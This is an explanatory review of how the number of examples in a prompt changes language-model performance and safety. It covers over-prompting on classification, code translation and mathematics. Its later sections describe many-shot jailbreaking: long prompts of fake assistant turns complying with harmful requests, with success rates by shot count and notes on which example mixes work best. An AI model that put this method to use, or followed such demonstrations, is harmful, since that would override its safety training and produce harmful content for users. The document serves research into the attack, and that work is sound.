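# How the Number of Examples in a Prompt Changes Language Model Performance and Safety

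## Examples in the prompt and what it means for more of them to hurt

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The text a person gives it is the prompt, which may contain a question, an instruction, a document or all of these. A prompt can also contain worked examples, each an input with its answer, placed before the question the user wants answered. Adding examples takes little effort and usually improves the answers up to a point, but beyond that point some models get worse at the task. When the examples show an assistant giving harmful answers, adding more of them can override the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

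### Learning from the prompt

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the context window, which is all the text the model can refer to while producing a response. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page in the AI company's developer documentation, compares the window to a "working memory", separate from the far larger body of text used in training.

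Tang, an engineer at Siemens, and colleagues there and at the Technical University of Munich used a typical layout for a classification prompt. As Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, describe it, the prompt assigns the model a role, states the task and its classes, lists the examples and ends with the item to classify. Their task was sorting software requirements into functional ones (what a program does) and non-functional ones (how well it does it). A small invented prompt in that layout:

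```
You are an expert in software requirements.
Label each requirement as functional or non-functional.

Requirement: The user can export a report as a PDF.
Label: functional

Requirement: Every page loads within two seconds.
Label: non-functional

Requirement: The shop emails a receipt after each purchase.
Label:
```

The right continuation is "functional". The two labelled requirements are demonstrations, also called shots, so this is a two-shot prompt, with a shot count of two. Without them, it would be a zero-shot prompt, and the model would have only the instruction to guide it.

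These terms spread with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. They called the model's adaptation to its prompt in-context learning. This does not change the weights, so the next prompt starts from the same model. Fine-tuning, the older method, does change the weights by continuing the training on a set of examples, typically thousands of them. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

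GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, which limited few-shot prompting to about a hundred examples. Context windows were still about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, but a year later some held a million or more, according to Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). As of late 2026, Anthropic's current models have a million-token window by default, enough for roughly 5,000 to 50,000 demonstrations as long as GPT-3's. Many-shot prompting, which uses dozens to thousands of demonstrations, became practical only with these longer windows.

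In pre-training, a language model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text, and at the end of it the model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Before release, developers give it safety training, commonly by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more probable. When a user asks for help with building a weapon, the highly rated answer is a refusal. After this training, the model is much more likely to refuse than to help, although the knowledge needed to help may well still be in the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Many-shot jailbreaking attempts this without changing the weights, by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

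### What researchers plot

A shot-count curve plots a measure of a model's behaviour against the number of demonstrations. For tasks with a right answer, the obvious measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy can mislead when classes differ in size. If 90% of requirements are functional, a model that labels every requirement "functional" is 90% accurate but never identifies a non-functional one.

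The F1 score corrects for this by combining two quantities for each class. Precision, P, is the share of the items given a label that deserve it, and recall, R, is the share of the items deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, the model GPT-4o found 99% of the functional requirements, but only 85% of the requirements it labeled functional were correct, which gives an F1 of 0.92. When there are several classes, each has its own F1 score, and these can be averaged in two ways. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, while macro F1 counts all classes equally. The choice can change the apparent effect of adding examples. In a test with twelve classes, Tang and colleagues found that the weighted F1 of the small model Mistral-7B held steady as examples were added, while the macro F1 for the same outputs rose and then fell.

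Accuracy and F1 both look only at the answer that came out. Negative log-likelihood looks at the probability behind it. For an answer *a* to a prompt *x*,

NLL = −log P(*a* | *x*)

so a lower value means a likelier answer. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6 and one in ten thousand gives 9.2. For a correct label a falling curve is good news; for a harmful answer it is bad news. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 study of models from the year before, relied on this measure because it registers changes that are too small to show up in behaviour. Suppose that added demonstrations raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. A tester who tries fifty requests will most likely see no harmful answer in either case, yet the negative log-likelihood has halved.

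The behavioural measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Anil and colleagues used an automatic classifier to decide which responses counted as refusals.

Curves of negative log-likelihood often fit a power law. With *n* demonstrations,

NLL(*n*) = C·*n*^(−α) + K

The intercept C sets the starting level, and the exponent α sets how fast the model learns from examples. K is a floor that the value can't fall below, however many examples are added. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and with an α of 0.5, every fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the value. Two models can therefore differ in where they start, how fast they learn, or both. A safety measure that changes only the intercept delays learning, so the model needs more examples to reach the same value.

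### The shapes of the curves

In the simplest case, accuracy rises with the number of examples. GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, went from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few dozen. Four years later, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that performance was still improving at thousands of demonstrations on many datasets with large numbers of possible labels.

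Other curves level off as examples are added. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tests eleven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily over that range, while summarisation improved by less with each further batch of examples.

A curve that changes direction is non-monotonic. The best-known kind rises and then falls. Tang and colleagues named the fall over-prompting, meaning a loss of task performance caused by adding demonstrations beyond the best number. The effect persists in newer work. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (November 2026), adding demonstrations helped at first but eventually pushed scores below those of a prompt with none. For some models the best number is zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B, the smallest model Tang and colleagues tested, got worse from the start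 when given the examples most similar to each input.

Less often, performance falls and then recovers as examples are added. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had two sizes of GPT-3 translate French into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. With a bare prompt containing the names of the two languages, the smaller model scored 23.5 with no demonstrations, 18.0 with one and 24.1 with ten. The larger model went from 33.3 to 27.6 and back to 33.4. If they had tested only zero and ten demonstrations, they would have seen almost no change in either model. Any shot-count curve can mislead in a similar way, since a score that is still rising at the highest count tested may fall with more examples.

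### Two meanings of "hurt"

Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs to find out what had gone wrong with one demonstration. The example had influenced GPT-3 in an unintended way, with the model carrying over the content of the example sentence as though the new sentence continued the same story.

The demonstrated behaviour is what the examples in the prompt show, including their errors, format and tone. The target behaviour is what the evaluator or developer wants the model to do. The two often match. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, a guide for developers, has a sample prompt that asks for a phone's technical specifications as a list of named fields. Without examples, the model capitalises the field names. After one example with lower-case names, it uses lower case, as the developer in the sample wanted. But examples also show things their author didn't have in mind, and the guide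 warns that models may pick up these unintended patterns. It also warns that too many examples can make a model overfit, which means it matches the examples so closely that it handles new inputs badly.

"More examples hurt" can therefore mean two nearly opposite things.

When more examples hurt, the model may be following them less well. Tang and colleagues alternated examples from the functional and non-functional classes, so their prompts showed both labels. With more than twenty examples, LLaMA-3.2-3B lost the pattern and either called everything functional or guessed at random, neither of which the examples demonstrated.

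More examples can also hurt because the model follows them better and they show something unwanted. Many-shot jailbreaking is a clear example, since the demonstrations show compliance with harmful requests that the model should refuse. In Anil and colleagues' tests, the share of harmful answers rose monotonically with the number of demonstrations. This is successful in-context learning, but it causes harm. If the same data are plotted as the share of requests refused, the curve stays flat for the first few examples and then falls. Whether a rising curve is an improvement therefore depends on whose goal the vertical axis measures. *PANDAS* (2025) tested somewhat newer models and found that more demonstrations did not consistently produce more harmful answers.

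In the second meaning, more examples can hurt without an attacker. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports tests on composite questions, which require a model to combine two simple tasks, such as putting words in capitals and swapping their order. Demonstrations of the composite task helped, as expected. Demonstrations of the simple tasks on their own typically lowered accuracy, and adding more of them lowered it further, although they contained no errors and each was relevant to half of the problem. The falling accuracy alone doesn't show why this happened. The models may have imitated the simple tasks too faithfully, or they may have become confused. Telling these apart requires also measuring how often the same outputs match what the examples demonstrated. If those matches increase as accuracy falls, the model is imitating the simple tasks instead of combining them,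 but if both fall, it is failing to follow the examples at all.

### Four explanations and one question

There are four proposed explanations for these curves. The first is that the model uses the examples as evidence of what is wanted, starting with a prior (the probabilities it gives to the tasks or personas that might lie behind the text) and updating it with each example to form a posterior. The second is that the model uses a few examples to pick out a skill it already has (task retrieval), but uses many examples to fit a new pattern (task learning). The third is that length itself is the cause, because accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which Anthropic calls "context rot". The fourth is that many reversals come from measurement, where the choice of score, prompt format or shot counts creates a bend that is not in the model's underlying behaviour.

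One of these explanations may cover both task performance and safety. Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of the expected answers also follows a power law in the number of demonstrations on six harmless question sets. They took this as some evidence of a shared mechanism, and Anthropic writes that many-shot jailbreaking "can be seen as a special case of in-context learning". In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky, Potts and colleagues (2024) derive a single formula from the evidence view and apply it to both capability benchmarks and many-shot jailbreaking.

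All of this connects harmful compliance with harmless tasks that improve as examples accumulate. In over-prompting, harmless tasks get worse with more examples, and a power law that only falls towards its floor cannot describe that reversal. A single account of both harms would have to explain how more examples can make a model follow harmful demonstrations more closely, yet make it worse at a harmless task that the examples demonstrate correctly. Without such an account, the two harms have little in common except that both are measured against the number of examples.

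## How task performance changes as examples are added

Most of the experiments in which more correct examples lowered a score date from 2025 and 2026. In some, performance peaked at around five examples, while in others it was still rising slowly at five thousand.

### Sorting software requirements

Tang and colleagues tested seven models released between 2023 and early 2025, from LLaMA-3.2-3B, with 3 billion weights, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. Each model classified requirements from two collections, PURE and PROMISE, with 0 to 160 examples in the prompt. In PURE, each sentence is labeled functional or non-functional. PROMISE has the same two labels but also divides the non-functional requirements into kinds such as security and performance, making twelve classes in all.

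The researchers compared three ways of choosing examples. Random sampling picks them without regard to the new sentence that the model has to classify. The embedding method turns every sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks the examples whose numbers are closest to those of the new sentence. TF-IDF picks examples that share the new sentence's distinctive words, giving more weight to words that are frequent in the sentence and rare in the collection. TF-IDF gave the best results for every model except LLaMA-3.2-3B, which did best with random examples.

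With TF-IDF examples on PURE, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse from the start, and Mistral-7B kept improving. Size alone can't explain these differences, since Mistral-7B is smaller than LLaMA-3.1-8B. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Mistral benefited from being trained with a form of attention in which each layer can use only a limited stretch of the preceding text.

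The models ranked differently on the twelve-class task. The performance of both LLaMA models and Gemma-3-4B now fell steeply as examples were added, while the two GPT models, which had declined on the easier two-class task, showed no significant drop. DeepSeek-V3 improved notably between 120 and 160 examples. The difference in the GPT models' results may be partly because 160 examples spread over twelve classes is about 13 per class, compared with 80 per class in the two-class task, so they may not have reached the point where they would decline. The LLaMA models clearly had reached it, and LLaMA-3.2-3B started assigning several classes to a single requirement and became much worse beyond 80 examples.

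Tang and colleagues also relabelled PROMISE. The original labels followed an old edition of an international software quality standard, and the nine new ones followed the current edition. All seven models then reached their best scores with fewer examples. The researchers attribute this to the new labels being closer to what the models had learned in training, which left less for the examples to add. Having fewer classes could have had the same effect.

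The published graphs give few numbers for the declines, so their direction is clearer than their size. Peak scores are better documented. With 10 to 20 well-chosen examples, LLaMA-3.1-8B reached a weighted F1 of 95% on the two-way PROMISE task, one point above the best older model fine-tuned for it.

### Translating code

Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2026) measured the fall in performance in a larger experiment, reported in *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*. They had three Google models translate short programs between C, C++, C#, Java, Go and Python, with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 examples in the prompt. They used 200 programs for each of the 30 ordered pairs of languages, which came to 90,000 translations across all models and example counts. To isolate the effect of the number of examples, they drew the examples at random from a separate pool and kept the rest of the prompt to a bare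 instruction.

A translated program may fail to compile (the step that turns code into something a computer can run), crash when run, or give different output from the original. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues recorded which of these failures, if any, each translation had. Their main score, "Pass@1", is the share of translations that compiled, but elsewhere the name usually means the share that passes functional tests, a much harder standard. Of the translations from C# to C++, 97% compiled but only 22% were fully correct.

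The share of Gemini 1.5 Flash's code translations that compiled rose from 53.8% with no examples to 61.8% with 25, then fell to about 56% with 625. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share rose from 57.4% to 61.8%, then fell to about 58%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's changed less, from 55.1% to 55.9% and then to about 55%. Each figure is based on 6,000 translations, so its sampling error is below one percentage point. The drops for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash are too large to be chance, but the Lite model's drop of about one point may well be.

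Gemini 1.5 Flash's BLEU scores, which measure textual similarity, kept rising slightly up to 625 examples, even though fewer of its programs compiled. A tester who relied on BLEU alone would have missed this decline. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues think the models may have been copying surface patterns from the examples at the expense of working code.

The mix of errors also shifted. The first 5 to 25 examples mainly reduced compilation failures. At 125 and 625 examples, fully correct translations became rarer, and the dominant failures were programs that crashed or gave the wrong output. The researchers describe this as a move from problems with syntax to problems with meaning, but the fall in Pass@1 means that compilation failures increased too. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they rose from 38% of translations at 25 examples to about 42% at 625. The extra examples seem to have worsened both the syntax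 of the programs and their behavior.

Increasing the number of examples from 25 to 625 lengthened the average prompt from about 22,000 tokens to about 556,000. This raised the estimated price of a translation by Gemini 2.0 Flash more than 21-fold, and the translations were worse. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues expect that carefully chosen examples would reduce the decline, but they tested only randomly chosen ones.

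### Mathematics and larger counts

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, found the same rise and fall on mathematics problems. They gave four small models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini) solved problems from a synthetic collection, tested them on other problems from the same collection and ran each condition 20 times. All four improved and then declined as examples were added, including Mistral-7B, whose model family kept improving on software requirements.

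They then tested two versions of Qwen2.5, adapted by its developers for million-token prompts, with up to 1,300 examples. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, though it fell less for the 14-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one. A model therefore can't necessarily use all the examples that fit in its context window.

Hu and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Three examples in the prompt improved performance as much as fine-tuning on 5,000. As the number of examples grew further, performance kept improving with fine-tuning but declined with prompting. The additional examples therefore contained useful information, which the models could learn through changes to their weights but not from a prompt.

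The evidence for a decline in algebra is weaker. Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to simplify expressions in which addition comes before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20 instead of 11. The prompt stated this rule. They write that accuracy stabilised at around ten examples and in most cases declined beyond 50. However, they describe varying the number only from 0 to 50, and they tabulate scores only for 0 and 10. The levelling off is plausible, but their statement is the only support for the decline.

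*AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for a single model across many tasks, and the effects of adding examples differ greatly between tasks. The table below shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that exactly matched the expected text. A dash means the computer ran out of memory.

| Task | 0 examples | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 16.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
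| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 20.3 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 29.8 | 31.8 | 56.0 | 52.2 | – |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 45.6 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | – |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 13.6 | 10.7 | 14.6 | 45.6 | – |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (MathQA) | 1.2 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | – |

The effect of adding examples depends on both the task and the model. Between 256 and 512 examples, the score on MathQA halved while the score on SVAMP tripled, though both are sets of math problems. On GSM8K, the score fell 15 points with eight examples, then recovered as more were added. On QNLI, Llama-3.2-3B peaked at just 57.9% with 512 examples and slipped to 52.6% with 1,024.

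Some of these scores reflect the form of the answers more than their content. QNLI and CoLA are yes-or-no tasks, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 20% or 17% must have given many answers that did not match the expected wording. The early rises come partly from the model learning how to word its answers, and some of the later falls could come from the model no longer using the expected wording.

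Ou and colleagues concluded that no fixed number of examples suits every question. Their method adds examples in batches. After each batch, it prompts the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it is confident enough to answer the question, and it stops adding examples when the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ enough. The method beat every fixed count on all seven tasks they tried with Qwen2.5-7B. But it also puts the most relevant examples first, so the improvement does not come from the number of examples alone.

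### Where gains last

The clearest lasting gains come from tasks in which the examples are the model's only source for what to do. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) altered the rules of arithmetic and left the model to work out the change. The nine kinds of change included making a plus sign mean multiplication, adding five to every result, and reversing the digits of every number. There were five test sets of 405 problems each. With no examples, most models scored just under 20%, because the ordinary answer is still right for about a fifth of the problems.

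| Model | 0 examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.7 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.0 | 29.4 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 |

All the models in the table with 7 billion weights or more were still improving slowly at 512 examples, except Llama3-8B, an older model that improved moderately and then dropped sharply after 128 examples. The two smallest Qwen models ended with lower scores than they started with.

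One reason the first examples help so much is that a single example fits many rules. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by having another model turn the reasoning behind each wrong answer into a small program. If the program reproduced every example in the prompt and the model's own answer, they counted the answer as a valid alternative. Accepting these alternatives raised GPT-5's score by 59 points with one example in the prompt, but made almost no difference with 16 or more. By then few alternative rules were left, and further gains came from finding the intended one.

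A large part of the difficulty came from the meanings the model had already learned for the arithmetic signs. When O'Brien and colleagues swapped the meanings of familiar signs, Qwen2.5-72B got about 45% right with 512 examples. When they replaced the signs with arbitrary letters, it got 99.6% right with both 64 and 512 examples, so hundreds of examples don't necessarily reduce accuracy.

Telling a model the rule usually worked better than any number of examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with the rule and no examples, but 47.3% with 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 did better with the examples, scoring 87.7%, compared with 83.7% with the rule.

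Tasks with many possible labels are the other main case. In Banking77, a model has to sort bank customers' questions into 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 5,390 examples, enough to fill its window of 128,000 tokens. Its accuracy was 43% with no examples, 68% with one per intent, 73.3% with two, 80.8% with 50 and 82.3% with 70. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by then but had not started to fall. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did better than the small one at low counts, but its accuracy dropped at the highest.

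Upasani and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on other tasks with 0, 4, 16 and 32 examples. Scores on two tests of extracting facts from documents rose at every step, one from 39.7% to 89.7% and the other from 74.2% to 96.4%. Translation between German and English gained two or three BLEU points and was still improving slightly at 32 examples. On a set of school science questions, four examples raised accuracy from 38.8% to 93.7%, and adding more made little difference. Four examples can hardly have taught the model that much science, so most likely they showed it what form the answer should take. Performance clearly declined only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 48.0% to 51.9% with four examples and fell back to 48.8% with 32.

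### Models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. An example in a prompt can include a worked solution, called a chain of thought, along with the question and answer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these reasoning models with ordinary ones on prompts of up to 128 examples. As examples were added, ordinary models improved steadily on classification, but on mathematics with worked solutions their scores were unstable and often fell, even for models with 70 billion weights. Reasoning models mostly improved. For example, Qwen3-14B's score on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% less reasoning. When its reasoning was switched off, it scored 65.8% with 128 examples.

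The divide between ordinary and reasoning models is less clear than these results suggest. Chung and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a fresh set of examples, averaging scores over five random orders. This time, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-14B went from 58.4% on geometry with 16 examples to 57.4% with 90, a change no bigger than reordering the examples can produce. Llama-3.1-8B, also an ordinary model, rose from 23.6% to 32.8%. The reasoning model Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0% with 16 examples to 72.7% with 128 on questions about detective novels.

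GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, showed no single trend either. When the number of examples increased from 16 to 128, its score on the detective novels rose from 80.5% to 85.7%, but its score on geometry stayed at about 76%.

It is also unclear what reasoning models learn from worked solutions. Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with copies of the first one, so the steps no longer matched the problems. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% on geometry instead of 67.0%, and Qwen3-14B scored 70.6% instead of 73.1%. They take this as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the examples. But Qwen3-8B had started at 57.6%, so it made most of its gain even with mismatched solutions, which means something else in the prompt helped more than the correct steps did.

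In the algebra tests, ten examples could substantially lower a reasoning model's accuracy. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved 95.5% of Fioravanti and colleagues' easiest expressions with no examples and 80.5% with ten random ones. This was a single run on 200 expressions, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a 15-point drop. On a harder set, the examples raised the same model's accuracy from 36% to 48.5%. Examples helped the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash when the prompt laid out the steps on separate lines, but made little difference or lowered its accuracy when the prompt put the steps in a list.

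How well a model already does a task is a better guide to whether examples will help than whether it is a reasoning model. Examples helped when the model lacked the rule or did poorly on the problems, and the worst loss came where it was already solving nearly all of them. GPT-5, a reasoning model, gained more from examples on altered arithmetic than any other model tested, so these results don't support withholding examples from all reasoning models.

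### Choosing and ordering the examples

Adding examples can raise or lower a model's accuracy on the same task, depending on how the examples are chosen. Upasani and colleagues showed this with Llama-3.1-8B on Banking77 by comparing selection methods at the same number of examples. When they chose examples at random from the whole collection, accuracy rose and then levelled off. When they chose the examples most similar to each customer's question, with equal numbers for every intent, accuracy fell from 83.4% with 77 examples to 67.4% with 5,390. When they chose the most similar examples from the whole collection, regardless of intent, accuracy was the best of all at 77 examples but then declined even further.

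Their explanation is that the closest matches are the most useful examples at first, but a long list of them is repetitive, and random examples cover more of the task. An experiment on Banking77 would have shown over-prompting if it had used only similar examples, and steady gains if it had used only random ones. Tang and colleagues also used similar examples for their main curves, which may have made the declines steeper. Similarity can't be the whole cause, however, because performance also fell in code translation, where the examples were random.

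On reasoning problems, examples similar to the test question can hurt performance from the start. Chung and colleagues found that the most similar examples worked better than the least similar on Banking77, but worse than either the least similar or an unselected set on geometry, number theory and detective novels. Two questions about right-angled triangles can look alike but need different methods, so a model that copies the method from a similar example can go wrong. One test problem in the study calls for dropping a perpendicular to the longest side, while the closest match in the collection uses the fixed proportions of a triangle with a 60-degree angle.

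Models also did better with solutions in their own style. Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.6% on geometry with 16 model-generated solutions that reached wrong answers, compared with 23.6% with correct solutions from the dataset. On number theory, Qwen3-8B's score peaked at 89.6% with 32 solutions written by the larger Qwen3-14B, then fell to 81.2% with 128. With solutions it had written itself, its score peaked at 91.1% with 64 and fell only to 88.5% with 128. Expert examples are therefore not always the best to add, at least for weaker models. The advantage of a model's own solutions shrank as models became more capable.

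The order of examples affects classification less than reasoning. When Upasani and colleagues reshuffled the examples for Banking77, a classification task, accuracy changed by two or three points. Chung and colleagues found that the effect of order stayed small on classification tasks but grew on reasoning tasks as they added worked solutions. They then devised a way to arrange the examples so that the subject changes gradually from one to the next. With 16 geometry examples, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.0% to 81.2%. With 128 examples, the gain had almost disappeared, and the score was 76.0% again. Because the new order helped most when there were few examples, scores that had been flat as examples were added now declined.

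### How large the declines are

The table lists declines for which the researchers published numbers. It leaves out the many curves that rose or levelled off, so it gives an idea of how large declines are but not how common they are.

| Task | Model | No examples | Best score (examples) | At the highest count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that compiles | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.8% | 61.8% (25) | about 56% (625) | Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues |
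| QNLI | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 78.0% (256) | 66.7% (1,024) | Ou and colleagues |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 48.3% (256) | 23.2% (512) | Ou and colleagues |
| GPQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 48.0% | 51.9% (4) | 48.8% (32) | Upasani and colleagues |
| Banking77, similar examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 83.4% (77) | 67.4% (5,390) | Upasani and colleagues; SambaNova for no examples |
| Number theory, a stronger model's solutions | Qwen3-8B | – | 89.6% (32) | 81.2% (128) | Chung and colleagues |
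| Geometry, gradual order | GPT-5.2 | – | 81.2% (16) | 76.0% (128) | Chung and colleagues |

The falls range from 3 to 25 percentage points. Wherever there is a score for no examples, the longest prompt still did at least slightly better than the prompt with none, so over-prompting lost only part of the earlier gain. But LLaMA-3.2-3B on software requirements, DeepSeek's reasoning model on easy algebra and the smallest Qwen models on altered arithmetic all did worse with examples than without, as did some of the newer models in the November 2026 study of context engineering.

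The declines begin at different numbers of examples and different prompt lengths. Performance peaked at 4 examples on graduate science questions and 256 on QNLI, and the long-context Qwen models did not drop sharply on mathematics until after 900. Code translation peaked at about 22,000 tokens, while random examples from Banking77 still improved performance slightly at 128,000.

The amount of new information in the examples is a better guide to the shape of the curve. Performance tends to peak early when the model can nearly do the task already, as with the relabelled requirements and the easiest algebra, or when the examples repeat one another, as with the similar questions in Banking77. It keeps rising when the model can learn an unfamiliar rule, or the boundaries between 77 labels, only from the examples. Upasani and colleagues similarly argue that examples work best when they supply new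 information about the task.

Redundant examples explain why scores stop rising, but not why they fall. An example that adds no information should leave the answer unchanged, yet Gemini wrote working code less often when its prompt included 600 more correct translations. Llama3-8B got worse at altered arithmetic after 128 examples, even though it was still getting most of the problems wrong and could learn the rule only from the examples.

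## How safety behaviour changes as harmful examples are added

Adding examples of harmful answers to a prompt has mostly made models more likely to answer harmfully, whereas adding correct examples of a harmless task can eventually lower a model's score. The study that began this research, by Anil and colleagues, tested 2023 versions of five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Developers have since replaced all five, so the measured rates of harmful answers are out of date. The way the rates changed as examples were added still matters, because it is the main evidence on whether a model learns from harmful examples in the same way as from harmless ones.

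### Claude 2.0 and its contemporaries

Anil and colleagues used three kinds of test. The first used requests that break large AI companies' usage policies, such as requests for help with disinformation. The second used yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third used harmless questions, but the examples showed an assistant insulting the user.

The most detailed results are for Claude 2.0 on the policy-breaking requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that it answered harmfully, according to a classifier that agreed with about 98% of 2,000 human judgments.

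| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, so each was probably measured on 256 requests, and 0.4% would be one harmful answer. With up to eight examples, the attack had no effect that a test of this size could detect. The average rate of harmful answers across the four categories then rose from 2% at 16 examples to 29% at 64 and 59% at 205.

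Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. Three of the four categories were still rising clearly, but in the discriminatory category, going from 128 to 205 examples added only three points, which is within sampling error.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports that its attack on Claude 2.0 fails with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, but this summary fits some of the tests better than others. With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the violent or hateful requests. However, it insulted the user in more than half of its replies after about 8 examples and in more than 90% after 256. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for every model tested to give the malevolent answer almost every time, although Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens limited how many it could take. The results probably differ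 because of both what the model has to produce and what its training had discouraged. A personality answer is one word, whereas a harmful request calls for paragraphs of the kind that safety training most directly targets.

A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. HarmBench's developers had tried other attacks on the model, and the best succeeded on 2%. The 31% rate is lower than the figure in the table, perhaps partly because the test was stricter and counted an attack as successful only if the answer carried out the harmful behaviour or clearly attempted it.

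The examples had to be varied, but they did not have to cover the topic of the final request. Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content after examples drawn only from the discrimination category, and the attack failed. When they drew examples from every category except deception, the attack worked as well as it did with examples of deception. In most other categories, leaving out the matching topic made the attack weaker, but its success still rose steadily with the number of examples.

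A model that only copied the content of its examples would not behave like this. Examples from a single category could come from an assistant with one particular fault, while varied ones are more typical of an assistant that answers anything. Matching the examples' topic to the request still helped on HarmBench, most of all when there were few examples. The pattern is similar when models classify bank customers' questions. Closely matched examples work best when there are few, and their advantage over varied examples shrinks as more are added.

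### The fitted curve

Anil and colleagues fitted a power law to the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, with C setting the starting level, α the speed of learning and K the floor:

NLL(*n*) = C·*n*^(−α) + K

With one example, *n*^(−α) equals 1, so the value is C + K. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), which is 0.71 if α is 0.5 and 0.93 if α is 0.1.

It matters which of these numbers a safety measure changes. Suppose, for example, that the harmful answer is a single word and K is zero. The model has a 50% chance of giving that answer when the negative log-likelihood falls to 0.69, which happens at *n* = (C / 0.69)^(1/α).

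| | C | α | Chance after one example | Examples needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.9 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| C doubled | 13.8 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 |
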